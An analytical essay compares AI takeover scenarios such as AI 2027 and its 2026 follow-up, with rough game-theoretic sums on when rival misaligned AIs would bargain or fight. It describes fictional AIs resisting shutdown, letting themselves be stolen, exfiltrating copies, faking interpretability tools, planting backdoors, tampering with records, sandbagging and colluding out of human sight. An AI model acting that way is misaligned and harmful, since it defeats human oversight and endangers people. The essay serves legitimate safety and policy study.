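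*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from AI Futures Project, gives Consensus-1 much the same role but is more cautious about both the chips and the alignment.

### Defecting part-way through

The riskiest period is while the replacement is under way. Appendix P gives the example of a side that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. That side would have to fight both the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI and all of its opponent's infrastructure. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that defecting would be extremely risky, but they do not work out the odds.

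A rough calculation, which is not in *AI 2027*, suggests that whether a side would still be stronger if it defected partway through replacing its chips depends on how unequal the sides are. Suppose the sides have strengths A and B, and the first defects after replacing a fraction r of its chips. It still commands (1 − r)A, but the replaced chips now count against it, so it faces B + rA. It is stronger only if r is less than ½(1 − B/A).

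If the two sides are equally strong, the defector is outnumbered as soon as it has replaced a single chip, so neither side ever gains by defecting. In the slowdown ending, if strength is measured by computing power, America starts with 5 units to China's 1. With 30 per cent of its chips replaced, America would have 3.5 against 2.5. It would stay ahead until it had replaced 40 per cent, so replacing the 30 per cent given in the appendix would not deter it from defecting.

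| Strength of the two sides | Stronger side stays ahead until it has replaced | Position at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 per cent | Behind, 0.7 to 1.3 |
| 2 to 1 | 25 per cent | Behind, 1.4 to 1.6 |
| 2.5 to 1 | 30 per cent | Level, 1.75 each |
| 5 to 1 | 40 per cent | Ahead, 3.5 to 2.5 |
| 10 to 1 | 45 per cent | Ahead, 7 to 4 |

A side loses its lead by the time it has replaced half of its chips, however strong it is. This supports the decision in the story to aim for a supermajority of chips. The weaker side is outnumbered at every stage, so only the stronger side is a concern. By this reasoning, the stronger side should replace its chips first. In the story, the two sides keep pace with each other so that neither gains by breaking the deal.

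Kokotajlo and colleagues' partial answer is for the two countries to replace the most important chips first. If the first 30 per cent of America's chips controlled half of its strength, America would be behind by 2.5 to 3.5 after replacing them. But the two sides would have to agree on which chips matter most, and America would have to give up its most valuable systems at the start. The new AI would also need control of weapons, factories or power supplies, because it could not use force with chips alone.

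The side that is ahead may also not gain from a war. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, America would win 83 per cent of the time before the replacement begins and 58 per cent of the time once it is 30 per cent complete. War becomes less attractive to America with every chip it replaces, so if America preferred the treaty at the start, it should still prefer the treaty later. The danger is that this preference changes in the meantime, for example because of a breakthrough in weapons or because the White House reassesses its odds. A change of mind is plausible, since the President had chosen in February 2028 to race for victory rather than make a deal.

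### A rigged successor

All of this assumes that Consensus-1 is what both parties think it is. In *AI 2027 Response*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Gatlen doubted that the weaker AI could be sure of this in the race ending, where Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI design the successor together. If Agent-5 is much more capable, it could hide a flaw in the design that its partner would never find.

Gatlen compared this to what economists call a lemon problem. A used-car buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will pay only a low price, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell. DeepCent's AI would likewise want a larger share to make up for the risk of being cheated, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would accept.

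The race ending gives reasons to take this seriously. Agent-5 has already built a fake interpretability tool, which supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 also puts backdoors into the copies of itself that handle government secrets. An AI that deceives its overseers this way would presumably try the same on a rival, and DeepCent-2, which is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, might not notice.

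One reply is that checking a design can be easier than inventing it. The weaker AI could insist on a simple design and reject any part it did not understand. The slowdown ending similarly relies on Safer-2 to check Safer-3, a smarter model that humans can no longer read. But Safer-3's developers want the check to work, whereas the weaker AI's opponent helps build Consensus-1.

The gap between the rivals is also narrower in the slowdown ending, where OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 in February 2028 and DeepCent's by a factor of 150. DeepCent's AI would have a better chance of spotting a trick in that ending, so the objection applies more strongly to the race ending.

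Gatlen accepted that a weaker AI would have some leverage, since it could get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb datacentres, or persuade the world to shut both AIs down. He put the chance that DeepCent's AI has enough influence to make a contract worthwhile for Agent-5, if negotiating had no downsides, at about 70 per cent. This leverage gives Agent-5 a reason to want a deal but not a reason to keep to an honest design, because a rigged successor would end the threat just as well and leave Agent-5 with everything.

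### Getting the goals into the successor

Even two honest AIs might not manage to write down what they want. Gatlen argued that an AI's values are fused with the rest of its network, so nobody can simply extract them and put them into another system. Gatlen guessed a 90 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transplant its own values with over 99 per cent accuracy. During that time, human overseers might become suspicious or someone else might build a better AI. The two AIs might prefer to fight rather than accept that delay and uncertainty.

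Gatlen says this figure, like all the probabilities in the post, is based on intuition, and admits to knowing little about verifiable contracts. But the underlying difficulty is real and could be worse for larger networks.

Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing Agent-5 only to protect it, without trying to copy its own tangled drives. Two rivals could similarly build a successor that serves them both without copying the values of either. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that Agent-4 can try designs that contain copies of itself. Both methods require the old AIs to survive in some form, so that the successor can serve or consult them. The methods are therefore poorly suited to a complete merger, but they could work for a successor that only referees between the rivals.

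The treaty in the slowdown ending requires even less. Consensus-1 needs to know only which parts of space DeepCent-2 may use, not why DeepCent-2 wants computing hardware. In the LessWrong comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, one reader doubted that "ownership" would mean much on that scale. Another replied that ownership has always meant being able to control how something is used and keep others away from it. Consensus-1 could enforce this with a robotic police force that stopped each AI from taking more than its share.

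This seems a good answer to the problem of copying values, but it leaves the treaty with many questions to settle. For example, a party might build a weapon entirely within its own region or find a resource that the treaty does not mention. Consensus-1 would have to decide such cases for as long as the deal lasted, and its designers could not intervene if they disliked its decisions.

### Drawing lots instead

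Gatlen suggested that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI might skip the joint successor and hold a lottery in which the loser is deleted. In Gatlen's example, a fight has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of being won by Agent-5 and a 10 per cent chance of being won by DeepCent's AI. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of survival for Agent-5 and 20 per cent for DeepCent's AI would double each one's chance of surviving.

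The lottery keeps the four-to-one ratio between the AIs' chances in a fight, which is a natural choice but not the only one. The Nash bargaining solution would instead split the gain from avoiding a fight equally, giving Agent-5 a 65 per cent chance and DeepCent's AI 35 per cent.

With a lottery, the AIs don't have to mix their values, because the winner carries on as it is. But someone has to delete the loser, which will have reason to fight once it knows the result. Gatlen asked how the AIs could ensure the deletion without giving one of them the power to delete the other beforehand. No stronger third party exists to run the draw, which is Powell's objection to lotteries between states. Gatlen concluded that this problem might rule out any form of cooperation.

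An enforcer like Consensus-1 could run the draw. Its task would be simpler than governing space forever, but the AIs would still have to build it together, check it, and install it on most of the world's chips, so they might as well ask it to enforce a division instead. Agent-5 in particular prefers safety to speed, so a guaranteed share would suit it better than a one-in-five chance of deletion.

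### Misaligned AIs that can align other AIs

To make a deal through a successor, DeepCent-2 has to succeed at alignment, the task that defeated its own developers.

Kokotajlo and colleagues give several reasons why an AI might do better than humans at aligning a successor. In the race ending, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has perhaps ten human alignment researchers with access to its secret work. By November 2027, Agent-5 has worked out how to build a next-generation system that is loyal to Agent-5.

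Gatlen found it implausible that Agent-4 could make Agent-5 loyal in about a month, giving it a 7 per cent chance of solving alignment well enough in that time and a 21 per cent chance of believing that it had. If Agent-4 wasn't convinced, it would have good reason to stall, because a disloyal successor would be as dangerous to it as to humans. It might secretly work below its ability on the new model, or draw attention to safety problems in the design. A rival's AI would have even more reason to hesitate over a successor that it had only helped to design.

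The story does not describe DeepCent-2 solving alignment. If only Agent-5 or Safer-4 knows how, DeepCent-2 has to rely on its opponent's methods, which makes it easier to hide that the successor is rigged. Safer-4 could teach DeepCent-2 what it knows, but DeepCent-2 would then have to check what it was taught.

The two AIs can accept some risk that the successor will fail, as long as it offers each of them better prospects than war. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.7 of the prize to one side and 0.1 to the other. If a failed successor leaves both with nothing, some division of the prize will satisfy them as long as the chance of success is above 80 per cent, because their war values add up to 0.8. A more destructive war lowers the required chance. With Gatlen's figures for a fight, which add up to 0.5, it only needs to be above 50 per cent.

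AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario presents the guarantee as less certain than *AI 2027* did. The AIs in the later scenario are fairly certain, but "not entirely confident", that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals, and they go ahead anyway.

### Racing before the first chip is replaced

Staged replacement offers no protection until it starts. In *AI 2027* the AIs strike their deal in July 2028. In August, factories are still converting to make the new chips, and by October the new chips are still a minority of the total, though a significant one. In the meantime, each side can use its old chips to get stronger.

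A few months is a long time at the speeds in the story. In February, OpenBrain does AI research at 200 times the ordinary speed, so it makes about 17 years of ordinary progress each month. DeepCent, at 150 times, makes between 12 and 13. At those rates, which would probably be higher by July, America's lead grows by about four years every month. A party that expects to gain on its rival has a reason to negotiate slowly, or to sign and then delay the chips.

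The successor helps with one part of this problem: if the rising side can bind itself through a successor, it can promise not to demand more later, which removes the reason for preventive war in Fearon's example of shifting power. But the rising side will want to make this commitment only if it believes the declining side would otherwise attack. If it doubts the threat, it gains by waiting. DeepCent-2, which makes the offer in July, is on the weaker and probably declining side.

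The other remedy is for both sides to stop training new AIs while the factories produce the chips. AI 2027 describes no such freeze, and its robots and new technologies continue to multiply through the autumn. The January 2026 scenario includes a freeze, enforced at first by shutting down most of the world's AI chips.

### The hardware that the plan needs

Inspectors can use a chip's hardware to verify which program it is running but not the program's goals, so the AIs must settle the question of Consensus-1's goals while they are designing it. After that, inspectors only have to verify that the chips on both sides run the approved version. The decoy treaty works because Chinese inspectors could do this for every chip in America without learning about the secret deal.

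The AIs in *AI 2027* plan to use something like flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes. Manufacturers would add a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to an AI chip. The second processor would let the chip's owner prove claims about their use of the chip without revealing other secrets, and could also enforce rules. Possible uses include checking a chip's location, limiting the computing power used to train a model, and letting rivals test each other's models in private.

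According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking how an owner uses its chips, because nobody could interfere with a large number of them unnoticed. For a guarantee about future use, the enclosure must also permanently disable a chip before an attacker can get around the rules or steal the chip's secret keys.

Consensus-1 needs a guarantee that its chips will never run a forbidden AI, but Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the chips only as tamper-evident, which means that tampering can be detected. That could be enough late in the process, when Consensus-1 can punish anyone who tampers. Early on it can't, and a side could break open its new chips and use them against its rival. The chips therefore most need to be able to disable themselves when tampered with in the first few months, when the stronger side can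 still win a fight.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated how far off some of this hardware was:

- Tamper-evident chips were highly feasible within one to five years. They would help to catch violators but would not stop tampering without separate enforcement.
- Secure cryptography on the chip, which lets it sign messages to prove its identity, was one to three years away, with medium feasibility. Many AI chips could already do this, but nobody knew how well they would resist a determined attacker.
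- A full flexHEG would be harder. It needs a secure processor that others can verify and an enclosure that nobody can break into.

Counting from 2025, the first estimate runs from 2026 to 2030, so tamper-evident chips by the summer of 2028 look possible. America has also made a start in the story, where it requires tamper-resistant devices, including location trackers, on all chips in December 2027. But the chips in the deal have to withstand attacks by a superintelligence, which is much harder than withstanding attacks by human engineers. The defenders would also have superintelligent help, and it is hard to know which side that favours.

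Checking that nobody is training a dangerous AI is easier than guaranteeing that every chip obeys a particular AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, led by America and China, that would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Its members would find existing chips through supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, then track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. This is practical because frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

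Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not exist. If they are right, humans could start enforcing a treaty of restraint, such as the verified slowdown that Axios reported, before anyone has built the chips for a deal between AIs.

Making enough of those chips also takes time. Replacing the existing chips takes several months in *AI 2027*, but the AIs in AI Futures Project's January 2026 scenario estimate nearly a year, partly because the robot-driven manufacturing boom has barely begun. If each side replaced its chips at a steady pace over a year, a country with five times its rival's strength would remain stronger than everything opposing it combined for almost the first five months.

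## How other scenarios of 2025 handle rival AIs

Three months after *AI 2027* appeared, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which describes five possible futures and gives each two endings. Rival AIs strike a deal in only one of the ten endings, and that deal is very similar to the one in *AI 2027*. In six, people or companies stay in charge. Two are about a confrontation between America and China, and in the remaining one, AIs that serve humans keep fighting rogue AIs.

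These numbers are not probabilities. The web edition, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, explains that the team chose the scenarios partly to provoke thought. It also gives the two questions behind them: whether AIs that do AI research bring rapid progress, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The same two questions account for much of the difference between the other scenarios published in 2025, most of which include no deal between AIs.

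### Many AIs and one successor

In the ending with a deal, nobody has a monopoly on superintelligence. The American company FrontierAI and its Chinese rival UnboundAI have almost fully automated their research by the summer of 2028. FrontierAI releases its best system, Pantheon, that November. UnboundAI responds two months later with Sage and lets anyone download two of its three versions. By the end of 2029, second-tier companies are also releasing superintelligent models.

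In early 2032, drones the size of birds kill dozens of political and business leaders within 24 hours. The new leaders all want to build robots much faster. People gradually realize that most of the advanced AIs were only pretending to be aligned, and that the AIs' real goals differ and often clash. The AIs have been negotiating in secret for months because they fear that open conflict would lead to mutual destruction. They agree to build a successor, Descendent, which will pursue a weighted compromise between their goals and inherit everything they control. They work out how to align it in six weeks, and four months later Descendent starts to reshape the world.

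Özcan and colleagues cover this in a few paragraphs. The AIs in *AI 2027* need special chips, inspectors and a staged replacement before they can rely on their successor, but Descendent's makers just conclude "with high confidence" that it will do what they agreed. Özcan and colleagues do not explain how the makers set the weights or what stops one of them from rigging the design. Having many parties could make rigging harder, since a hidden flaw would have to get past several inspectors with different aims. It could also make things worse for a weak AI, because the others could agree to leave it out.

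The deal turns out better for people than the one in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where the joint successor kills everyone. A few of the AIs behind Descendent still care about humans, so Descendent spares a network of safe zones that together are the size of North America. People there are healthy and comfortable but can never leave. They lose interest in having children. By 2196 only 220 million remain, while Descendent has colonised hundreds of star systems.

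Part of one planet is very little to give up compared with hundreds of star systems, so even AIs with a small weight in the compromise can get it protected. This suggests that humans are more likely to survive a bargain among many misaligned AIs than a bargain between two, because there is a greater chance that at least one of them cares about humans. There is also a greater chance that one of them wants something people would find horrible.

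The other ending of the same scenario begins from the same point in early 2030, with the same companies and equally capable AIs, but this time the AIs mostly act in line with human welfare. They coordinate across countries so well that something close to a world government emerges, and they remain in conflict with a class of rogue AIs that seek ever more computing power. Nobody offers the rogues a settlement. Perhaps they are too weak to be worth bargaining with, although Özcan and colleagues do not discuss this. The spread of power is the same in both endings, and the difference is alignment. Several superintelligences can coexist without a secret bargain if their goals mostly agree.

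### One AI gets there first

Two of the best-known takeover stories of 2025 follow a single AI. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February. His misaligned AI, U3, escapes its developer's control, provokes a war between America and China, and kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a comparable story in their September book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, escapes from the company that trained it, gathers money and computing power, and releases a plague.

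Both stories set one AI against humanity and are mainly about whether people could stop it. A rival AI of equal strength would complicate the argument without making the outcome any better for humans. Leaving out such a rival also reflects an assumption that the first AI able to take over will act before a second is strong enough to demand a share. U3's war makes sense on that assumption, because if America and China wreck each other's defences, an AI with no rival can only gain. In *AI 2027*, a real war between the two countries would destroy much of what the two AIs hope to divide.

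How likely rival AIs are to make a deal depends heavily on how fast AI improves near the end. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) has two branches that differ in this speed. The comparison is useful because both branches start from the same world in 2032, when AIs become better programmers than any human. However, the scenario is a LessWrong post written over three Sundays, and its author says it is not very well researched.

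In the fast branch, the AIs help invent algorithms that learn from little data, as brains do, and superintelligence follows in a few months. An American company is ahead and decides for itself how fast to go, while the government is poorly informed and does not intervene. The company tries to train its AI to love humans and mostly fails. The AI is fond enough of people to leave them on Earth while it uses the rest of the universe for its own purposes. About a century later, its values have drifted, and it returns to take the solar system too.

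In the slow branch, superintelligence is about 18 months away from the same starting point. A rival that is three months behind but moving at the same speed would have covered five-sixths of the distance when the leader reached superintelligence. If getting there took only three months, that rival would still be at the start. A lead that would be decisive in a fast takeoff may therefore matter little in a slow one.

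### States fight, or deter each other

In the slow branch, AIs improve by learning on the job, so progress depends on how many of them are at work and on the judgement of human researchers. China has more robots and more researchers, and it edges ahead. America responds with heavy sabotage, China retaliates, and after a year or so the exchange grows into a war fought mostly by drones and robots. China wins because its industry grows faster, and it reaches superintelligence and neutralises America's nuclear weapons before the war turns nuclear.

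China's AI does what China's leaders want. They take 95 per cent of the galaxies and give the other 5 per cent to the rest of the world's population. romeo says this is not a judgement about which country is better at controlling AI, and admits the real outcome of a Chinese victory could be much worse.

The 5 per cent is a gift rather than the result of a bargain, because the losers have nothing left to threaten or trade by the time China hands it over. Before the war, America could have asked for far more, even with only a one-in-five chance of winning. Fearon's account of shifting power explains why the two might still fight. America is falling behind and has no reason to believe that a stronger China would honour generous terms.

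Özcan and colleagues' scenario "Arms Race" has a similar rivalry. The American and Chinese governments both take over AI development and hide it. In February 2028, an American cyberattack on the power supply of China's main AI project sets China back by a month. China attacks the power grids around American datacentres, but gas generators limit the damage. In July, China's president offers a pause in military AI, and America refuses because it cannot check that China would comply.

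The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, China invades Taiwan. Both sides have automated most of their command structures, so retaliation takes seconds, and before long the two countries are bombing each other's datacentres. In the other, China blockades Taiwan and threatens to use nuclear weapons unless America halts its secret programmes. America's president gives way, and the two sides agree to pause selected military AI projects and settle some trade disputes. Neither can tell whether the other is complying, so the European Union and several neutral countries send auditors to datacentres and chip factories. The peace is shaky, and people hope it will last two more years, by which time tamper-proof chips could replace the existing ones.

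In these endings, AIs plan and fight but do not pursue goals of their own. Any deal therefore has to come from governments, and the main obstacle is verification.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), an influential paper rather than a scenario, argues that states might keep each other in check without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a state that alone had superintelligence could dominate or disarm the others, so rival powers would sabotage its project first. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and if those failed they could attack the datacentres themselves. Because every power would know this, none could safely race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,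 by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and suggested ways to make it more stable, such as building datacentres far from cities and making clear in advance what would provoke an attack.

If *Superintelligence Strategy* is right, rival superintelligences would not exist until governments agreed to build them, so there would be none to make the secret deals in *AI 2027*. The argument depends on sabotage being easy, effective and hard to defend against. Sabotage is a weaker deterrent in the two fictional arms races. An attack that delays China by a month and leaves its leaders more desperate does not deter anyone for long, and in romeo's slow branch sabotage starts the war. Deterrence also requires each side to know how close the other is to superintelligence, because a state that misjudges its rival's progress may attack too late or for nothing.

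### People stay in charge

*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (L Rudolf L, February 2025), published two months before *AI 2027*, gives several reasons why a world full of very capable AIs might not fall under the control of any of them. In this scenario, several companies stay close to the frontier, and freely available models are not far behind. A new rogue AI would enter a "teeming ecosystem" in which others have already taken the easy profits. A few AIs earn enough to pay for their own servers, but if these AIs become too numerous, teams of humans and AIs poach their customers.

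Hacking also gets harder in this scenario. AIs write more secure code than people do, and by 2028 they can prove mathematically that an important program has no flaws, although proofs cost extra and many developers skip them. AI self-improvement is slower than enthusiasts hope. Anthropic has superhuman AI researchers in 2028, but they still need expensive experiments and are not vastly better than humans at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

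By 2027, researchers learn how to train a model to accept later changes to its goals. Anthropic shares the method with OpenAI and Google and asks the State Department to pass it on to Chinese laboratories, but the department refuses. An AI that accepts correction has no separate interests to bargain for. Two such AIs could still negotiate, but on behalf of their owners, as Safer-4 does in *AI 2027*.

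People can control individual AIs without controlling the future. In the scenario's closing reflections, a thousand people give orders to a thousand obedient AIs, but competition still decides which projects grow and which decline, and whatever spreads fastest eventually wins. A deal to limit competition might therefore be worth having even if every AI is loyal.

One commenter under the post argued that a crowded market would not protect anyone. The commenter said that smarter systems would still find plenty to gain as long as no AI had reached human level in everything, and that a takeover would not depend much on hacking anyway. The commenter's calculations pointed to superintelligence within a year after the scenario's AIs begin to improve themselves. L Rudolf L told another reader that AI research does speed up in the story, but people barely notice because hardly anything after 2028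 is limited by a lack of raw intelligence. The disagreement is again about takeoff speed, because a thousand weaker competitors may not be able to contain a system that becomes far more capable than the rest within a few months.

People stay in charge in "Diplomacy", a scenario by Özcan and colleagues. In late 2027, an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers while trying to make quick profits for a user. Its copies share a memory and a goal, so they cooperate without bargaining, and they steal or swindle about $140,000 before the authorities shut them down. The incident frightens governments while the technology is still weak enough to contain. America and China set up a hotline and later agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. In one ending, this agreement leads to an international licensing system. In the other, the restrictions start to give way in 2031, when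 America announces a year-long pilot of AI research agents and China follows within days.

In "Big AI", the AIs remain tools that need human supervision, and three American companies with about 85 per cent of the market hold the bargaining power. When the European Union tries to limit their use of data, the companies coordinate their response and threaten to withdraw. The EU backs down because European businesses cannot manage without them, and a breakdown would hurt Europe much more than it would hurt the companies. In "Plateau", AI progress stalls, and no system becomes capable enough to make a deal.

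AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, belongs with this group. The contrast with *AI 2027* is less surprising because *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast. The team thinks governments should make a deal, but when it tried in 2025 to predict what would happen, it wrote about deals between AIs.

### When a leader would bargain

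A leading AI has to choose between making concessions to a rival and getting rid of it. Fearon's model gives a rough idea of when concessions make sense. If everything at stake is worth 1, a fight is worth p − cA to the leader, where p is its chance of winning and cA is its losses from fighting. The leader would therefore give up at most 1 − p + cA to avoid a fight. The figures below are invented to show how much this amount can vary.

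| Situation | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's losses in a fight | Most it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can quietly disable the rival | 99 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| The rival would lose but could do great damage first | 99 per cent | 30 per cent | 31 per cent |
| The two are fairly evenly matched | 60 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

The rival has the same tiny chance of winning in the first two cases, but the leader would concede about twenty times as much in the second because the rival could do more harm before losing. Sable and U3 would be in the first case if a weak rival appeared late. The AIs that build Descendent are closer to the second or third case, since each fears mutual destruction.

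An offer of 1.5 per cent might still be worth making. A hundredth of the universe is an enormous gain for an AI that would otherwise get nothing, and a leader as cautious as Agent-5 might give up a little extra to remove the last bit of risk. But the leader would also have to spend time on talks, reveal something about itself and find a way to guarantee the deal. If it would lose more by doing all this than by fighting, it will disable the rival.

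The rival's power to do damage helps it only if the leader knows about that power and cannot remove it. This is Fearon's problem of private information in a new setting. A weak AI with hidden copies of itself around the world gains nothing from them until it reveals the threat, but describing the copies too precisely could help the leader find them. It would do better to say nothing until the copies are safe.

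A weaker AI can also threaten to expose a stronger one to humans. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing while humans still trust Agent-5. Suppose DeepCent-2 had a one-in-ten chance of persuading America to shut Agent-5 down. Agent-5 should then be willing to give up roughly a tenth of the future in exchange for DeepCent-2's silence, even if Agent-5 could easily win a fight. This leverage disappears once humans can no longer shut anything down, so a weak AI that relies on it has to get a binding deal before then. Humans must also believe the warning, and in the slowdown ending China's leaders do not believe a true one.

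A rival is usually easiest to stop when it is young, so a leader that expects it to grow has a reason to strike at once. Any AI strong enough to bargain must therefore have survived a period when someone could easily have stopped it. DeepCent-2 is protected by a nuclear-armed state, and Beijing would see an attack on its datacentres as an attack by America. Sage is protected because UnboundAI lets the public download two versions of it, and no one can recall a model once copies are all over the internet.

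## January 2026: a three-way deal among competing AIs

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, the misaligned Agent-4 finds shelter in China and spreads copies of itself across the internet, all within about a month. It then helps negotiate a deal that leaves humanity with the Earth and a quarter of space.

Steven Veld wrote the scenario during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him choose between possible events, and they consider the result at least plausible.

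### Two changed premises

Veld changed two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. In his version, several American companies are nearly tied, and Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. He also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent and the AIs more persuasive. He kept the original dates to avoid changing too much at once, but thinks much the same could happen in 2030 or 2035.

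At the start of 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind. Veld thinks such a close race makes companies more reluctant to slow down for safety, but also leads them to release powerful models earlier to raise money, so the public sees the dangers sooner. In the story, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from hospital software to make it faster, and four patients die.

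Having more companies also means having more kinds of AI, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. Elaris cares about its reputation for reliability, and its model, Elara-3, turns out well. The government therefore has another powerful AI to rely on when it has to decide whether to shut down Agent-4.

The second premise answers a complaint about *AI 2027*. A LessWrong reader had asked why Agent-4 did so little to save itself in the slowdown ending, when it could have planted a backdoor, let a competitor steal it or interfered in office politics. A member of the team called this the best objection they had received, although no player had tried these strategies in their war games. In his comments on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo concedes it was a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

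### Agent-4 lets China steal it

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers gather evidence against Agent-4, which expects them to shut it down. It could copy itself to outside computers, but it would then have little computing power, no excuse if anyone caught it and no powerful allies. Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, so it instead lets the next Chinese theft succeed, without the hackers knowing that they had help.

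DeepCent gives the stolen copy to its own AI, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1, which is also misaligned, secretly starts a few copies of Agent-4, talks to them and decides to cooperate.

Veld explained this decision in the comments on AI Futures Project's blog. Deep-1 could try to learn from Agent-4 without its consent, but each way of doing so has a drawback:

- Working out Agent-4's methods from its weights would be slow.
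- Copying large parts of its network could change Deep-1's own goals.
- Agent-4 would notice if Deep-1 put it to work as a researcher, and could deliberately do the work badly.

Agent-4 offers full cooperation or none. It can insist on this because it has another option. Deep-1 has less time, since American companies have far more computing power and will outpace it if nothing changes.

The two AIs form "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of both work together throughout DeepCent. This is looser than the mergers that Dai and Alexander described, because each AI keeps its own goals, as companies do in a joint venture.

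### Why neither AI betrays the other

Veld writes that each AI would ideally "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". The pact holds because neither becomes able to seize power alone. Agent-4 contributes its greater intelligence and research insights, while Deep-1 contributes DeepCent's computers and the trust of its staff.

A rough calculation, which is not in the scenario, shows when either AI would gain from betraying the other. The AIs later put their joint chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent. Suppose that Deep-1 would get two-thirds of what they win and Agent-4 one-third, the ratio they later use to divide space. Cooperation then gives Deep-1 an expected 6.7 per cent of everything and Agent-4 an expected 3.3 per cent. If each AI cares only about its expected share, it gains from betrayal only if its chance of winning alone is above that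 percentage. Agent-4 is therefore easier to tempt, because its share is smaller.

Unlike a joint successor, this kind of guarantee needs no special chips or inspectors, and it works immediately. But it lasts only while each AI needs the other, and Agent-4's position weakens quickly because it cannot take back knowledge it has shared. By late October Deep-1 is almost as capable as Agent-4, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. DeepCent then freezes every copy of Agent-4 in case the American model is a saboteur, but Agent-4 has already copied itself to cloud servers and cryptocurrency-mining farms around the world.

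The merger at DeepCent therefore lasts less than a month, but the alliance continues. Deep-2 could now perhaps manage without Agent-4's research, but neither AI could hold off America alone.

One reader doubted that Deep-1 would have taken the risk, since Agent-4 was more intelligent and, with so many copies running, could presumably have seized control of the merged group. Veld replied that DeepCent's staff still decided what ran on their servers and trusted Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably have persuaded them to shut Agent-4 down. In that case, the staff would have helped enforce the pact without knowing about it.

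Veld conceded that Deep-1 would have been wiser to merge in stages. He was also unsure of the game theory, because Deep-1 might have had enough leverage to reject Agent-4's all-or-nothing offer. He said he would most like to expand this negotiation, which the scenario reduces to a single diagram.

### A 10 per cent chance of takeover

In America, the government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4 because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. He then uses emergency powers to transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

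On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its help to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. America sanctions countries that run Agent-4, and offers the rest a share of 15 per cent of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their datacentres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and cautiously begin to use Agent-4.

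A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog connected Agent-4's plan to be stolen with an earlier essay in which Kokotajlo used the conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover. In both cases, the newcomer allies with some of the locals instead of fighting everyone at once.

As tensions rise, many of these governments put Agent-4 in charge of weapons, and it hacks into the weapons of others. Deep-2 gains control of much of China's military technology. Agent-4 also works with terrorist groups to prepare biological weapons, but neither AI can break into any country's nuclear command systems.

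The two AIs estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against one another. Waiting would make things worse, because America's computing power will soon make Elara-3 far more capable than either of them. They decide to force a crisis and settle for a deal if it fails.

In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. America's leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that the AIs behind the threats do not fear retaliation as people do. America destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably won't get the war they need and contact Elara-3 without any human watching.

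They tell Elara-3 that they are ready to use all their weapons if they have to fight. In exchange for peace, they will leave the Earth alone and take a share of space.

| | Deep-2 | Agent-4 | Elara-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of space | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent, for America and its allies |
| The Earth | No claim | No claim | A free hand |
| Main strength | China's military and DeepCent's computers | Influence over more than a dozen governments, and biological weapons | America's lead in computing power |
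| What its side hears | The arms control treaty only | The arms control treaty only | Everything, but only at the top of the American government |

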